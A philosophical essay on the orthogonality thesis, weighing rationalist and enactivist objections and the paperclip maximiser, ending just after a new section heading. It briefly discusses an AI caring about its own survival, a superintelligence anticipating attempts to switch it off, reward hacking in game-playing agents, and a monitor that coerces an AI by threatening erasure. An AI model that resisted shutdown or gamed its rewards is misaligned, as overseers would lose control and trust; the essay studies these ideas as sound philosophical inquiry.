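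Much of his evidence comes from young children. To predict what will happen next, an infant has to learn what the people around her want and believe, and represent this from their point of view as well as her own. The same ability helps her notice when somebody has caused harm or acted unfairly. In their second year, children try, without encouragement or reward, to help a stranger who is struggling with a task. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair.

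Railton also connects cooperation with problem-solving. By some accounts, a two-year-old child on her own solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds, unlike even adult chimpanzees, will spontaneously join others in a task that requires each to play a part, and then share the rewards. People owe much of their later intelligence to language and to what others have found out, and both depend on most people being honest and helpful most of the time.

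Psychopaths seem to support the connection. Railton cites research in which they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, although films often portray them as brilliant and controlled.

Railton acknowledges that some manipulative people are quite intelligent and do well by taking advantage of others, but he answers that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. This is a good reason to think that a whole society of manipulators would not have got very far. It is less clear why this would stop a single superintelligence from being a manipulator, because it could learn from what cooperative humans have already written down. Several machines might also cooperate with one another but not with us. Railton notes that children themselves come to prefer people they see as members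 of their own group.

As Dung observes, Railton does not claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral. If Railton is right, most ways of producing general intelligence might also produce some moral sensitivity, which would be good news for anyone worried about AI. But such a tendency would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

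### Moral truths that motivate

A more ambitious argument, which Dung takes from Häggström's earlier work, aims to prove that every superintelligence would be moral. It relies on two views about ethics. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. The argument uses the version about motivation:

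1. There are objective moral truths. (Realism)
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind could know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. (Internalism)
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

These are respectable premises. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent did the same for internalism. At most 41 per cent could therefore have held both, and the real figure is probably a good deal lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism.

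Häggström calls a similar combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but concedes that if it were true, it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. His version of internalism is stronger than Dung's, because it requires the agent to act on what it knows. An agent can be motivated to do something and still want something else more. Many internalists also think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

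Bostrom replies to arguments like this with his distinction between intelligence and full rationality. He borrows an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares about the quality of his experiences, and when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone else. But when he plans ahead, he doesn't care what will happen to him on a Tuesday, so he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day.

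Parfit thinks that preferences like this are irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that but points out that the man could be excellent at predicting and planning. Similarly, even if objective moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed to fully understand them and be no worse at getting what it wanted.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, and that some desire is always needed as well. If he was right, no amount of moral knowledge could give the superintelligence a new motive unless it already had a suitable desire. Bostrom points out that his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways:

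- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring with it any of the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that it had nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, but which still pursued a given goal.

Dung replies to strong internalism without denying it. Amoralists are people who can tell you what is right but feel no inclination to do it. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but deny that she makes sincere moral judgements. She may be using the word "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory, or she may lack genuine competence with moral terms. Internalists can say the same about a superintelligence that turns everyone into paperclips. If they are right, the machine doesn't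 really judge that killing is wrong, but it still behaves the same way.

This seems to me the right diagnosis of the argument from internalism, but it means the description at the start has to be a little more modest. If a sincere moral judgement requires motivation, the machine doesn't understand morality in every sense. It still gives correct answers, writes excellent papers and predicts how people will react to wrongdoing, whether or not philosophers call its answers judgements.

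### Putting the goals before the ability

Dung thinks that a successful objection to the orthogonality thesis would have to show that "having specific final goals is a precondition for having, or learning ...". Müller and Cannon do not try to show this, and it is not part of the argument from realism and internalism. Both objections start with a mind that already has the abilities and concern which goals it would end up with.

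Rationalists hold that a mind acquires good goals as a result of becoming intelligent, whereas the constitutive objection holds that a mind has to care about something before it can become generally intelligent. The argument from relevance is a constitutive objection, and its second, third and fourth premises each supply part of what Dung asks for.

The second premise, that only an agent with concerns of its own can pick out what is relevant, supplies the precondition. But on its own it does not supply any *specific* goal. It is easy to confuse the following two claims:

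- For every highly capable agent, there is some final goal that the agent has.
- There is some final goal that every highly capable agent has.

The claim that every capable agent has some goal differs from the claim that all capable agents share a goal, just as "everyone has a mother" differs from "someone is everyone's mother". Bostrom can accept the first claim, because the paperclip maximiser has a goal. Only the claim about a shared goal conflicts with his view, and the second premise does not imply it.

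The third premise, that concern is fundamentally self-concern, is meant to fill this gap by specifying what every capable agent cares about. The argument also needs the fourth premise, that self-concern limits the final goals an agent can have. If any of the three premises fails, the argument does not meet Dung's condition.

If all three hold, they may still only add survival to a mind's final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis roughly as the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals, and this addition would refute that claim. But the paper explains the claim by saying that a very capable AI is not guaranteed to care about human welfare or the objective moral good, or to be averse to power. Having to care about its own survival as well would not guarantee any of these.

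The constitutive objection is less comforting than the rationalist one. If the argument from realism and internalism worked, a superintelligence would at least want to do the right thing. That would exclude pointless goals such as filling the universe with paperclips, though it might not keep us safe, since Müller and Cannon admit that the right thing could turn out to involve human extinction. On the constitutive objection, a mind necessarily cares about itself, but it might be just as indifferent to other people as a mind that cares only about paperclips.

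Häggström reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that shows another difference. We can picture a superintelligence's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and ask where such paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, all paths end at the goal that objective morality prescribes. There could also be some intermediate number of end points. These possibilities all concern what happens to goals once a mind is superintelligent. A constitutive objector instead limits where the paths can begin, arguing that a mind without the right concerns would never have become superintelligent.

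### Objections that are partly constitutive

Some authors, such as Heylighen, are hard to place on either side. He argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. He says that perception, learning and reasoning all evolved in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a constitutive objection, but the evidence for it is about evolved intelligence. The evidence also mainly shows that an animal's needs affect *what* it learns, and a creature that needed paperclips would presumably learn how to make them.

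Railton comes closest to the constitutive objection when he asks what an infant needs in order to learn anything. She has to notice patterns, form expectations and feel uncomfortable when an expectation fails, even if the failure does not affect her interests. Railton calls this curiosity. She also has to trust her senses and memory before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because she can't gather that evidence without using them. And she has to extend some initial trust to other people, or she would miss the experience that could teach her whom to trust.

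Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it does not answer this part of Railton's argument, because the motives come before the understanding. But these motives do little to limit final goals. As Railton describes it, curiosity operates even when the infant's own interests are not at stake, so it is not self-concern. It is also compatible with almost any other goal. A trusting and curious infant could grow up to be a nurse or a torturer. And a motive needed to learn something may not be needed to retain the knowledge. Somebody who learned Latin out of fear of a teacher can still read it years after the teacher has died.

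Müller and Cannon also provide some material for a constitutive objection, although they use it for a different purpose. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, whose task is always to follow orders and stay alive, and general intelligence to the general of an army. As the battle changes, the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may even decide to lose the battle to win the war. They refer to the frame problem here and ask how a purely instrumental intelligence could move from one frame to another.

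An enactivist would say that a mind without concern couldn't move between frames. Müller and Cannon instead draw the rationalist conclusion that a mind able to move between frames could also question its goals. Their example of a general who gives up a battle to win the war does not really support this, because she can do this brilliantly without ever asking whether the war is worth winning. She seems to need some fixed purpose to see that the battle no longer matters. If anything, this fits the enactive view that recognising relevance depends on caring about something, though caring about winning a war is very different from caring about one's own survival.

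### Which replies still work?

The rationalist and constitutive objections assume opposite directions of dependence between intelligence and goals, so a reply to one may not work against the other.

Dung's point that understanding morality does not entail caring about it mostly does not address the constitutive objection. An enactivist could agree that knowledge never produces motivation and still think that knowledge requires motivation. The amoral superintelligence is a problem for a careless version of the enactive view, which holds that a mind can recognise what is relevant to a subject only if it cares about that subject. A skilled con artist notices what matters to his victims, perhaps better than their friends do, without caring about them. Enactivists can fairly reply that he cares about the money, but then the concern that lets a mind recognise what is relevant need not have much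 to do with what that mind is good at understanding.

Hume's separation of belief and motivation does not rebut the argument from relevance either. Hume denied that a belief could produce action without a desire. He did not say that a mind with no desires could form useful beliefs about an open-ended world, so a Humean about motivation could accept the whole argument.

Bostrom offers three fallback positions to anyone who rejects Hume, and some answer the constitutive objection better than others. The suggestion that high intelligence might not involve self-motivating beliefs doesn't help, because the objection is not about those beliefs. The appeal to strong standing desires is more useful. Even if every capable mind had to care about its own survival, a stronger desire for paperclips could still override that concern whenever the two conflicted. The suggestion of a very alien mind is directly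 relevant, because such a system might not need anything like concern. But Bostrom says only that such a system might be possible, and the constitutive objector denies that it is.

Häggström explains why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal if it had both that goal and the intelligence to protect it. This does not answer the constitutive objector, who doubts that a mind could have both.

Häggström's remarks about accessible thoughts have a similar problem. He argues that a superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, because otherwise it would not be a superintelligence. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether a mind without concerns could satisfy the definition. Enactivists think such a mind would have no way of telling which of countless propositions were worth entertaining at a given moment. They can hold this view without claiming that there is any particular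 proposition it could not entertain.

Bostrom's separation of intelligence from rationality would fully answer someone who claimed only that a mind without concerns was unreasonable or lacked some deeper kind of understanding. It does not answer the constitutive objection, because even instrumental intelligence has to pick out what is relevant once it operates in the real world.

The man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference has a large and arbitrary gap in his self-concern, but it doesn't seem to make him stupid. He would still notice a loose stair carpet on a Tuesday, because a fall might leave him in pain on Wednesday. The example suggests that an intelligent agent's self-concern need not cover everything that happens to it, or follow any sensible pattern. It doesn't suggest that a mind could do without self-concern, since the man still cares about what happens to him on the other six days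 of the week. Parfit stipulated that the man was otherwise normal, and nobody has tested whether a real person with this gap could be.

The best reply to Railton is that a tendency allows exceptions. This reply also works against any constitutive objector whose only evidence is that intelligence and caring go together in animals, but not against someone who offers a reason why they *must* go together, as Jaeger and colleagues do when they argue that nothing can be relevant to a being that wants nothing.

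Dung's other reply addresses the constitutive objection directly. It uses the way engineers train AI systems with rewards to give examples of ability without any particular goal. This reply belongs with the question of whether a single arbitrary goal could serve as a concern.

### Agents and shmagents

Philosophers have had a very similar argument about ethics. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, defines constitutivism as the attempt to derive the requirements of morality and practical rationality from the nature of agency. Christine Korsgaard, for example, thinks that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. David Velleman gives a similar role to the aim of understanding oneself. If nobody can act without such an aim, perhaps we are all bound by whatever it requires, whether we like it or not.

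A common complaint is that the features every agent shares are too minimal to yield any substantial moral requirements. The same worry applies to the constitutive objection to orthogonality. Perhaps every capable mind must care about something or keep itself organised in some way, but these requirements may rule out few goals.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, makes a different objection by comparing agency to chess. If you keep moving your bishop like a knight, you are not playing chess, but this gives you no reason to stop unless you have some reason to play chess. Enoch thinks that, in the same way, failing to be an agent gives you no reason to change unless you have some reason to be one. He imagines a creature very similar to an agent but without the aim that agents must have. It answers "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent" when a constitutivist tells it that it is not really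 an agent.

Enoch's complaint is about where obligations come from, not about AI, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose enactivists persuade us that a system without concern is not an agent, does not think and finds nothing relevant. The system might still do something just like scheming, understanding chemistry and anticipating our attempts to switch it off, except that nothing would matter to it. If it did all this as effectively as an agent would, the enactivists would have won only an argument about words. Internalists are in the same position when they say that the amoral superintelligence makes no sincere moral judgements.

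This might not even defeat the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's thesis is about possible agents, so it wouldn't cover a system that was not an agent. Enactivists could then be right that every real agent cares about its own survival, even if the systems Bostrom wanted to warn people about still existed and didn't count as agents.

Ferrero defends constitutivism by contrasting agency with chess. You can stop playing chess to ask whether the game is worth playing, but you can't stop being an agent to ask whether agency is worth having, because weighing reasons is itself something agents do. Even a person considering suicide is asking whether there is good enough reason for it. So a shmagent who demands a reason to become an agent is already taking part in the practice it claims to be indifferent to.

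This may be a good answer to Enoch, but it doesn't transfer to a superintelligence. Ferrero accepts that things utterly indifferent to agency can exist, and denies only that they could take part in a rational argument about whether to become agents. A machine can make paperclips without taking part in that argument or demanding a reason for anything.

### The enactivist's best answer

An enactivist should question the assumption that the shmagent would be just as effective as an agent. Enoch was entitled to suppose that his creature was very similar to an agent, because he was asking what would give it a reason to change. But we can't settle what a system could do by supposing that it can do everything. Similarly, I can imagine a "shmar", a vehicle very similar to a car except that it has no source of energy, but it couldn't drive anywhere without one.

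On the enactive view, concern contributes to thinking because it lets an organism shift its attention as its circumstances change. A system with no concerns could do very well in circumstances like those its designers or training had prepared it for, but would go wrong in others. People could observe this difference without first deciding what "agent" means.

This is a much better answer than insisting on a definition, because it makes the second premise a claim about performance that evidence could support or undermine. Enactivists must then also say what kind of situation a system without concerns could not handle, and say so before anyone builds one that can.

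It also makes it harder to be vague about what concern is. If concern is any standing preference that lets a system tell what is relevant from what is not, the second premise is fairly easy to believe. But a preference for paperclips might then count as a concern, and the third premise looks false. If instead only something precarious, with an existence of its own to lose, can have concerns, a preference for paperclips does not count by itself. The enactivist then has to explain how a precarious existence helps a system tell what is relevant in a way that a sufficiently strong and well-connected preference could not.

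## The paperclip maximiser: can a mind with one arbitrary goal tell what matters?

A paperclip maximiser in a warehouse has to notice the wire and ignore nearly everything else. It has no needs, and nobody has told it which objects are important. Someone who thinks such a mind is possible will say that the goal is enough to determine which objects are relevant, because a thing matters to the maximiser if it affects how many paperclips there will be. On the enactive view, a goal can't determine what is relevant unless the agent has something at stake.

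Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that minds like this are possible. He defends a slightly restricted version of Bostrom's thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He defines intelligence as efficiency, meaning how well an agent achieves its goals in varied situations, regardless of how it works internally. He also identifies goals by behaviour, so an agent that ends up making ice cream from very different starting points has ice cream among its goals.

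The argument has three steps:

1. Superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical ideals and as physically possible agents.
2. If humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals.
3. The same is true of any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or indirectly.

### An agent that never has to ignore anything

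Armstrong's main theoretical example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent and can't be run as a program. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out uncertain about how its environment works and what earns reward, and treats every computable possibility as a hypothesis.

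AIXI gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The usual weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the hypothesis, so ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. AIXI adjusts the weights as observations come in and chooses the course of action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses.

None of this depends on what the reward is for. Armstrong points out that a designer could attach a reward to any goal whose achievement can be measured, and AIXI would pursue it about as well as any agent could. The intelligence measure associated with AIXI is also neutral between goals. It is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments and tasks, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

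In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remove the need for a reward signal by letting a utility function assign a value to each whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists if this function is continuous. Continuity here means roughly that a long enough initial stretch of a history determines its value to any desired precision.

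Some goals fail this condition. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*. It ought to press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. An agent that lasts forever could face a similar problem if its goal were to maximise the total number of paperclips ever made, but it would not if later paperclips counted for steadily less. These exceptions depend on the mathematical form of a goal, not on whether the goal is worthwhile or good for the agent.

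AIXI is still a poor test of whether a mind needs concerns to find what is relevant. It takes account of everything, including the colour of every door, so it never has to work out what to leave out.

No computer could do this. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer account, describes a computable version meant to do at least as well as any program that is at most *l* bits long and runs for at most *t* steps per cycle. But it takes about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long as such a program, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit. Even for programs of at most 300 bits, that is a factor of about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

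*From AGI to ASI* suggests that an agent's score on the AIXI measure could improve gradually with more computation and data. If so, AIXI might be a limit that real agents approach. But a real agent can approach it only by working out what it can safely ignore, and enactivists doubt that an agent without concerns could do that.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a badly chosen initial weighting of hypotheses can prevent even AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Better exploration can help. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. So an ideal agent with a single goal may need something extra to learn about its world, but what it needs is closer to the curiosity Railton finds in infants than to a concern for survival.

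### From the ideal agent to one that could exist

Armstrong accepts that AIXI is impossible in practice, so he uses a thought experiment to extend the argument to agents that could exist. He imagines a super-agent with AIXI's resources and the goal of making paperclips. It has to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would make as many paperclips as possible. The super-agent would find the most effective design there is. Its own impossibility doesn't affect the argument, because the AI it designs could still exist.

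Armstrong then lists what people must believe if they deny that an efficient agent could have some goal *G*. They must believe that a human society would fail to design such an agent even with a million years, huge resources and every motive to do it. They must also believe that no evolutionary pressure could produce one, no pattern of rewards could train one, and a rich society determined to achieve *G* could not do so itself. He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims".

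The thought experiment shows less than it seems to. The super-agent would find the best paperclip maker that physics allows, but we don't know how good that would be. A perfect engineer could design the fastest possible bicycle, but it would still be slower than a jet. If enactivists are right that a mind without concerns can't cope with an open-ended world, even the best paperclip maker without concerns would be rather limited, however intelligent its designer.

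The super-agent in the thought experiment wants paperclips, and the paperclip maker it designs need not want only paperclips. If caring about survival made a mind better at noticing things, the super-agent would design the paperclip maker to care about survival. Similarly, farmers who want their sheep moved use dogs that like herding but also like food, warmth and company. The paperclip maker may therefore have several other final goals, so the thought experiment does not rule out that every capable mind values its own survival in addition to its other goals.

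Armstrong's example of a determined society has a similar weakness. He treats the whole society as the agent, and he is surely right that a rich country could make a huge number of paperclips if it had to. But its citizens would still eat, sleep and worry about their children, and it is these citizens who would notice that the wire had rusted. An enactivist can agree that beings with concerns could organise themselves to serve an arbitrary goal.

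His argument about Oracles is harder to answer. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if somebody adopted a certain policy. A human-level AI with goal *G* could ask an Oracle what each of its options would lead to, and then choose the one that best serves *G*. Together they would make a superintelligence with goal *G*, so anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to say that nobody could build an Oracle.

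The human-level AI wouldn't need to think of rust. It could ask the Oracle how many clips it would get from the stored wire, and the Oracle would answer "none". The Oracle would have to work out that rust was relevant, and an enactivist could say it would need concerns of its own to do this. But if an Oracle with concerns still gave accurate answers, they would be as useful for making paperclips as for anything else.

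Armstrong does not claim to have proved his thesis for machines that humans could build. He distinguishes two ways it could be false. *Convergence* is the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, and *incompleteness* is the weaker claim that large categories of goals would be unavailable. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who expected it would try hard to prevent it. He admits that his arguments are less effective against incompleteness, which is all the argument from relevance needs.

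He also sets aside the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol inside a machine comes to be about something in the world, such as a paperclip. Many enactivists would say the difficulty lies in this problem.

### What rust is worth to a paperclip maker

Decision theorists have a standard way of measuring how much a fact matters to a goal, called the value of information. It is the result an agent can expect if it learns the fact before choosing, minus the result it can expect if it chooses without learning it. For a fact *F* with possible answers *f*, actions *a* and a number of paperclips *U*:

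Value of *F* = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*f*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U* | *a*, *f*] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U* | *a*]

Suppose the maximiser can use wire from its store or order new wire. The stored wire will make 1,000 clips if it is sound and none if it has rusted, and the chance of rust is 0.2. New wire will make 700 clips, because delivery takes up part of the day.

| Choice | Clips if the stored wire is sound (0.8) | Clips if it has rusted (0.2) | Expected clips |
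| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the stored wire | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Send for new wire | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Check for rust, then choose | 1,000 | 700 | 940 |

If the maximiser has to choose without checking for rust, it should use the stored wire and expect 800 clips. If it checks first, it can expect 940. Knowing about the rust is therefore worth 140 clips, and the maximiser should check as long as checking reduces its output by less than that. The colour of the warehouse door is unrelated to either kind of wire, so learning it would add nothing to the expected 800 clips.

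These values depend on the situation. If no new wire is available, knowing about the rust is worth nothing, because the maximiser will try the stored wire whatever it learns. If new wire would make 950 clips, the maximiser would order it without checking, and knowing about the rust would be worth only 40 clips. Even the colour of the door could matter if the owner painted the doors of leaky warehouses green. Jaeger and colleagues emphasise that nothing is relevant in every situation. A single goal and some beliefs are enough to make relevance vary in this way.

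Any other goal can take the place of paperclips. For a machine whose goal was to have as many green doors as possible, a door's colour would be useful information, but its rust might not be. With either goal, the calculation of what is useful doesn't refer to the machine's survival. A mind with one arbitrary goal therefore has an adequate standard for what matters.

But a mind can have a standard and still be unable to apply it. There are indefinitely many facts about the warehouse, and working out the value of each takes time that the maximiser could use to make clips. It could first estimate which calculations are worth doing, but that would take time too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who compared the frame problem to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

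Checking the facts one at a time wouldn't be reliable either, because some facts are useful only in combination. Suppose one of two crates contains good wire and was labelled as such, but there is an even chance that a prankster has swapped the labels. To find the wire, you have to read the labels and know whether he swapped them, and neither fact helps on its own. Even 20 facts can form more than a million sets, and the maximiser can't evaluate them all.

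### Heylighen's objection

Heylighen argues that separating values from intelligence would expose any mind to the frame problem. He puts the number of possible sequences of moves in chess at about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, and the number of possible 500-word answers, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, at 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>. In the real world, there is no limit to what could happen next.

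He applies this to a paperclip maximiser that tries to remove every obstacle to its plans. The obstacles include termites, earthquakes, nesting birds, sunspots and software bugs, and the remedies interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but risks rust, and replacing the metal with concrete risks concrete rot. A machine that had to work out how every combination of remedies would affect the number of paperclips would never finish.

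Organisms can tell what matters because they have inner evaluators that stand in for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that puts an animal off a poisonous berry. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these vicarious selectors. In Heylighen's account they form a hierarchy, with more abstract selectors added to older ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and a later selector lets it see the bush, anticipate the pain and walk round. The selectors deal with different parts of a situation and often conflict. For example, when an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, its fear may override its hunger.

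According to Heylighen, organisms never combine all these evaluations into a single utility function. He thinks this inconsistency makes them more adaptable, and that an AI that pursued only one goal could succeed only in a very small niche.

### Many evaluators can serve one goal

Heylighen's figures rule out exhaustive search whatever the searcher wants. A human chess player who also cares about her health, friends and reputation faces as many sequences of moves as a machine that cares only about winning. She copes with them by judging positions without playing out everything that could follow.

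Heylighen discusses a general method called hill-climbing, in which a system moves to whichever nearby option looks better and backs out of dead ends. The method requires a way to estimate how promising each small step is. With such estimates, someone writing a 500-word text could choose each word in turn by scoring all 10,000 candidates. This takes 5 million evaluations, instead of the 10<sup>2000</sup> needed to score every possible text.

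A machine can learn these estimates. A chess program can learn from lost games that an exposed king is dangerous, without valuing the king's safety for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could learn to inspect damp wire, distrust suppliers who deliver late and stop work when it hears an unexpected noise. It might have thousands of these evaluators, each as quick and local as a bitter taste, and keep the ones that helped it make more clips. Heylighen would find it hard to argue that only natural selection can produce them, since he describes reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever has earned it rewards, as a form of vicarious selection.

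If Heylighen means that an engineer couldn't replace a capable mind's values and leave everything else untouched, he has a good case. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't require values to be separable in that way. A mind that wanted paperclips and a mind that wanted green doors could differ in thousands of their evaluators, and turning one into the other might take years of retraining. Their values would then be part of their intelligence, as Heylighen says, but both minds could still exist.

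He also seems to assume that a maximiser has to find the best possible plan. It can instead compare the plans it has thought of by how many paperclips it expects each to produce. It will never deal with every obstacle, but it only has to deal with enough to make a great many paperclips.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines agents that are capable but imperfect. Such a bounded agent has a failure rate *δ*, which limits how far its chance of success can fall below that of an optimal agent. This guarantee covers goals up to a maximum depth *n*, which measures their complexity. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and produces an action. The same agent can therefore be competent at a set of goals, and a user can switch between them by changing an input. The definition does not require perfect search or favour any goal in the set, but it doesn't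 establish that anyone could build such an agent for the open-ended world.

Heylighen makes a stronger case that some evaluators should be independent of the main goal. An animal can be born with a fear of heights because many animals before it fell to their deaths, but a lone machine that drives off a cliff is destroyed before it can learn from the fall. The maximiser could practise in simulations or study other machines' accidents, but its designers might find it easier to build in a dislike of falling and some curiosity about new things. If these motives sometimes overrode the goal of making paperclips, the machine would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser.

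Even so, this argument supports having several motives and many local evaluators, and self-concern need not be among them. Animals have evaluators that mostly serve survival and reproduction because natural selection produced them. A different selection process could produce evaluators that serve something else. Heylighen himself thinks language models can pick out what is relevant without any drive to maintain themselves.

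### Training for almost any reward

Dung argues that current AI research gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In standard reinforcement learning, designers choose a rule for assigning rewards, called a reward function, and the system learns to get as much reward as it can. Dung claims that engineers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function. Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something as simple as the score in a video game. If having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal.

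He allows some exceptions, such as rewards that are too sparse. A machine whose only reward came after a hundred years, for making 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips, would have nothing to learn from until then.

Some of Dung's best examples are video-game systems, which often find a way to collect rewards without playing the game as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. Heylighen also discusses this behaviour, known as reward hacking, and compares it to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. He takes it as a warning against making a machine maximise one thing. The warning is sensible, but a machine that skilfully exploits a loophole for points is also an example of competence combined with a pointless goal.

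However, going round in circles in a video game does not show general intelligence, and Dung leaves open whether many different reward functions could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, broad ability would indirectly limit a system's goals. He is also unsure how far his argument applies to systems trained in other ways, because it is harder to say what their final goals are.

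Some goals are probably too simple to produce high intelligence. A machine rewarded for keeping a pebble on a shelf would soon have little left to learn. But a narrow reward can lead to broad abilities if getting it is complicated enough. A machine rewarded only for making paperclips in a real economy would do better if it learned about metallurgy, contract law and how to tell when a supplier was lying. Making paperclips is quite a good goal for developing broad abilities, since there could always be more paperclips and almost anything might affect how many there are.

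Even if only a few rewards could produce broad ability, engineers might train a machine with a rich mixture of rewards and then retrain it to care about paperclips. An enactivist might expect the retraining to damage the machine's ability. Di Paolo and colleagues give this some support by describing a robot that stopped approaching lights when its connections changed to maximise its own signal of success. But approaching lights was the robot's only skill, so the experiment is weak evidence about a mind with a great deal of general knowledge.

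The retrained machine would also have to keep learning. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* draws on the Big World Hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much larger than any agent that it will always seem to the agent to be changing, so a fixed set of evaluators would gradually go out of date. This is a problem for a machine that stops learning after training, but a paperclip maker would have a reason to keep learning, because it would make fewer paperclips with outdated evaluators.

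### Where does the list of facts come from?

An enactivist can reply that the wire example leaves out the difficult part, which is working out which facts to consider. The example supplies two actions, their results and the probability of rust. Somebody has also already picked out two candidate facts, the rust and the colour of the door, from everything that is true of the warehouse. The formula can only rank facts that are already on the list. Jaeger and colleagues similarly argue that no algorithm can identify a problem unless the rules of its small world already contain it, "explicitly or implicitly", and so algorithms never even encounter the problem of relevance.

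This is a fair objection to treating the formula as a complete account of how minds find what is relevant, but it is not obvious that caring would supply what is missing. Imagine a woman who makes paperclips by hand and whose family will go hungry if she fails. She has good reason to look for things that could go wrong, but she can be afraid of failing without knowing that iron rusts. She has to learn that from someone else or by seeing the wire snap.

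A machine might discover rust in much the same way. It predicts 1,000 clips from a coil of wire and gets none, so it compares this coil with ones that worked. Perhaps the bad coil is browner, or came from beside a leaking wall. The machine needs sensors that respond to something connected with rust, a way to form new categories, and a signal that its prediction has failed, which a shortage of paperclips could provide just as well as hunger could.

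Jaeger and colleagues could say that rust was already implicit in the machine's sensors and learning rules. But by that standard, whatever an animal can learn to notice is already implicit in its genes and senses, so animals wouldn't encounter the problem of relevance either.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* claims that a system that has only watched traffic lights may predict their sequence accurately but have no way to cope when one breaks, while an enactive system could intervene and explore. This seems a reasonable prediction about systems that learn only by watching. But a paperclip maker can also act and experiment, so the example isn't evidence against an intelligent system having an arbitrary goal.

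The same paper grants that reinforcement learning lets an agent evaluate its own behaviour by its results over time, but objects that the standard of success still comes from outside the agent. An enactivist who wants to limit orthogonality has to explain why an outside standard would make the agent worse at finding what is relevant. Knowing about the rust is worth 140 clips whether the goal came from a programmer, evolution or an accident.

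Armstrong suggests that even if a capable mind had to value its own survival, a designer could use this to make it serve another goal. People with a gun to their heads will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. The designer could build a machine with an intelligent part that valued self-preservation above everything else, and a simple monitor that measured progress towards making paperclips and punished or erased the intelligent part if it fell behind. The machine as a whole would make paperclips, even though its intelligent part had all the self-concern that enactivists require.

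An enactivist could object that the intelligent part would want paperclips only to stay alive, so they would not be its final goal. Armstrong expects that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon want paperclips for their own sake, as hostages sometimes take on the aims of their captors. He gives no evidence that a machine would do the same, but if one did, its concern for its own survival would have helped give it an arbitrary final goal.

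## A paperclip maker that also values its own survival

If enactivists are right that no mind can be highly intelligent unless it cares about its own survival, a defender of the orthogonality thesis can easily reply that the paperclip maker could care about its survival too. It would still want paperclips for their own sake, and a designer could still replace the paperclips with grains of sand or digits of pi. The thesis would have to exclude agents that want nothing but paperclips, but it could still include most of the others.

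How much this reply concedes depends on what the agent does when its survival and its paperclips conflict.

### One choice and four designs

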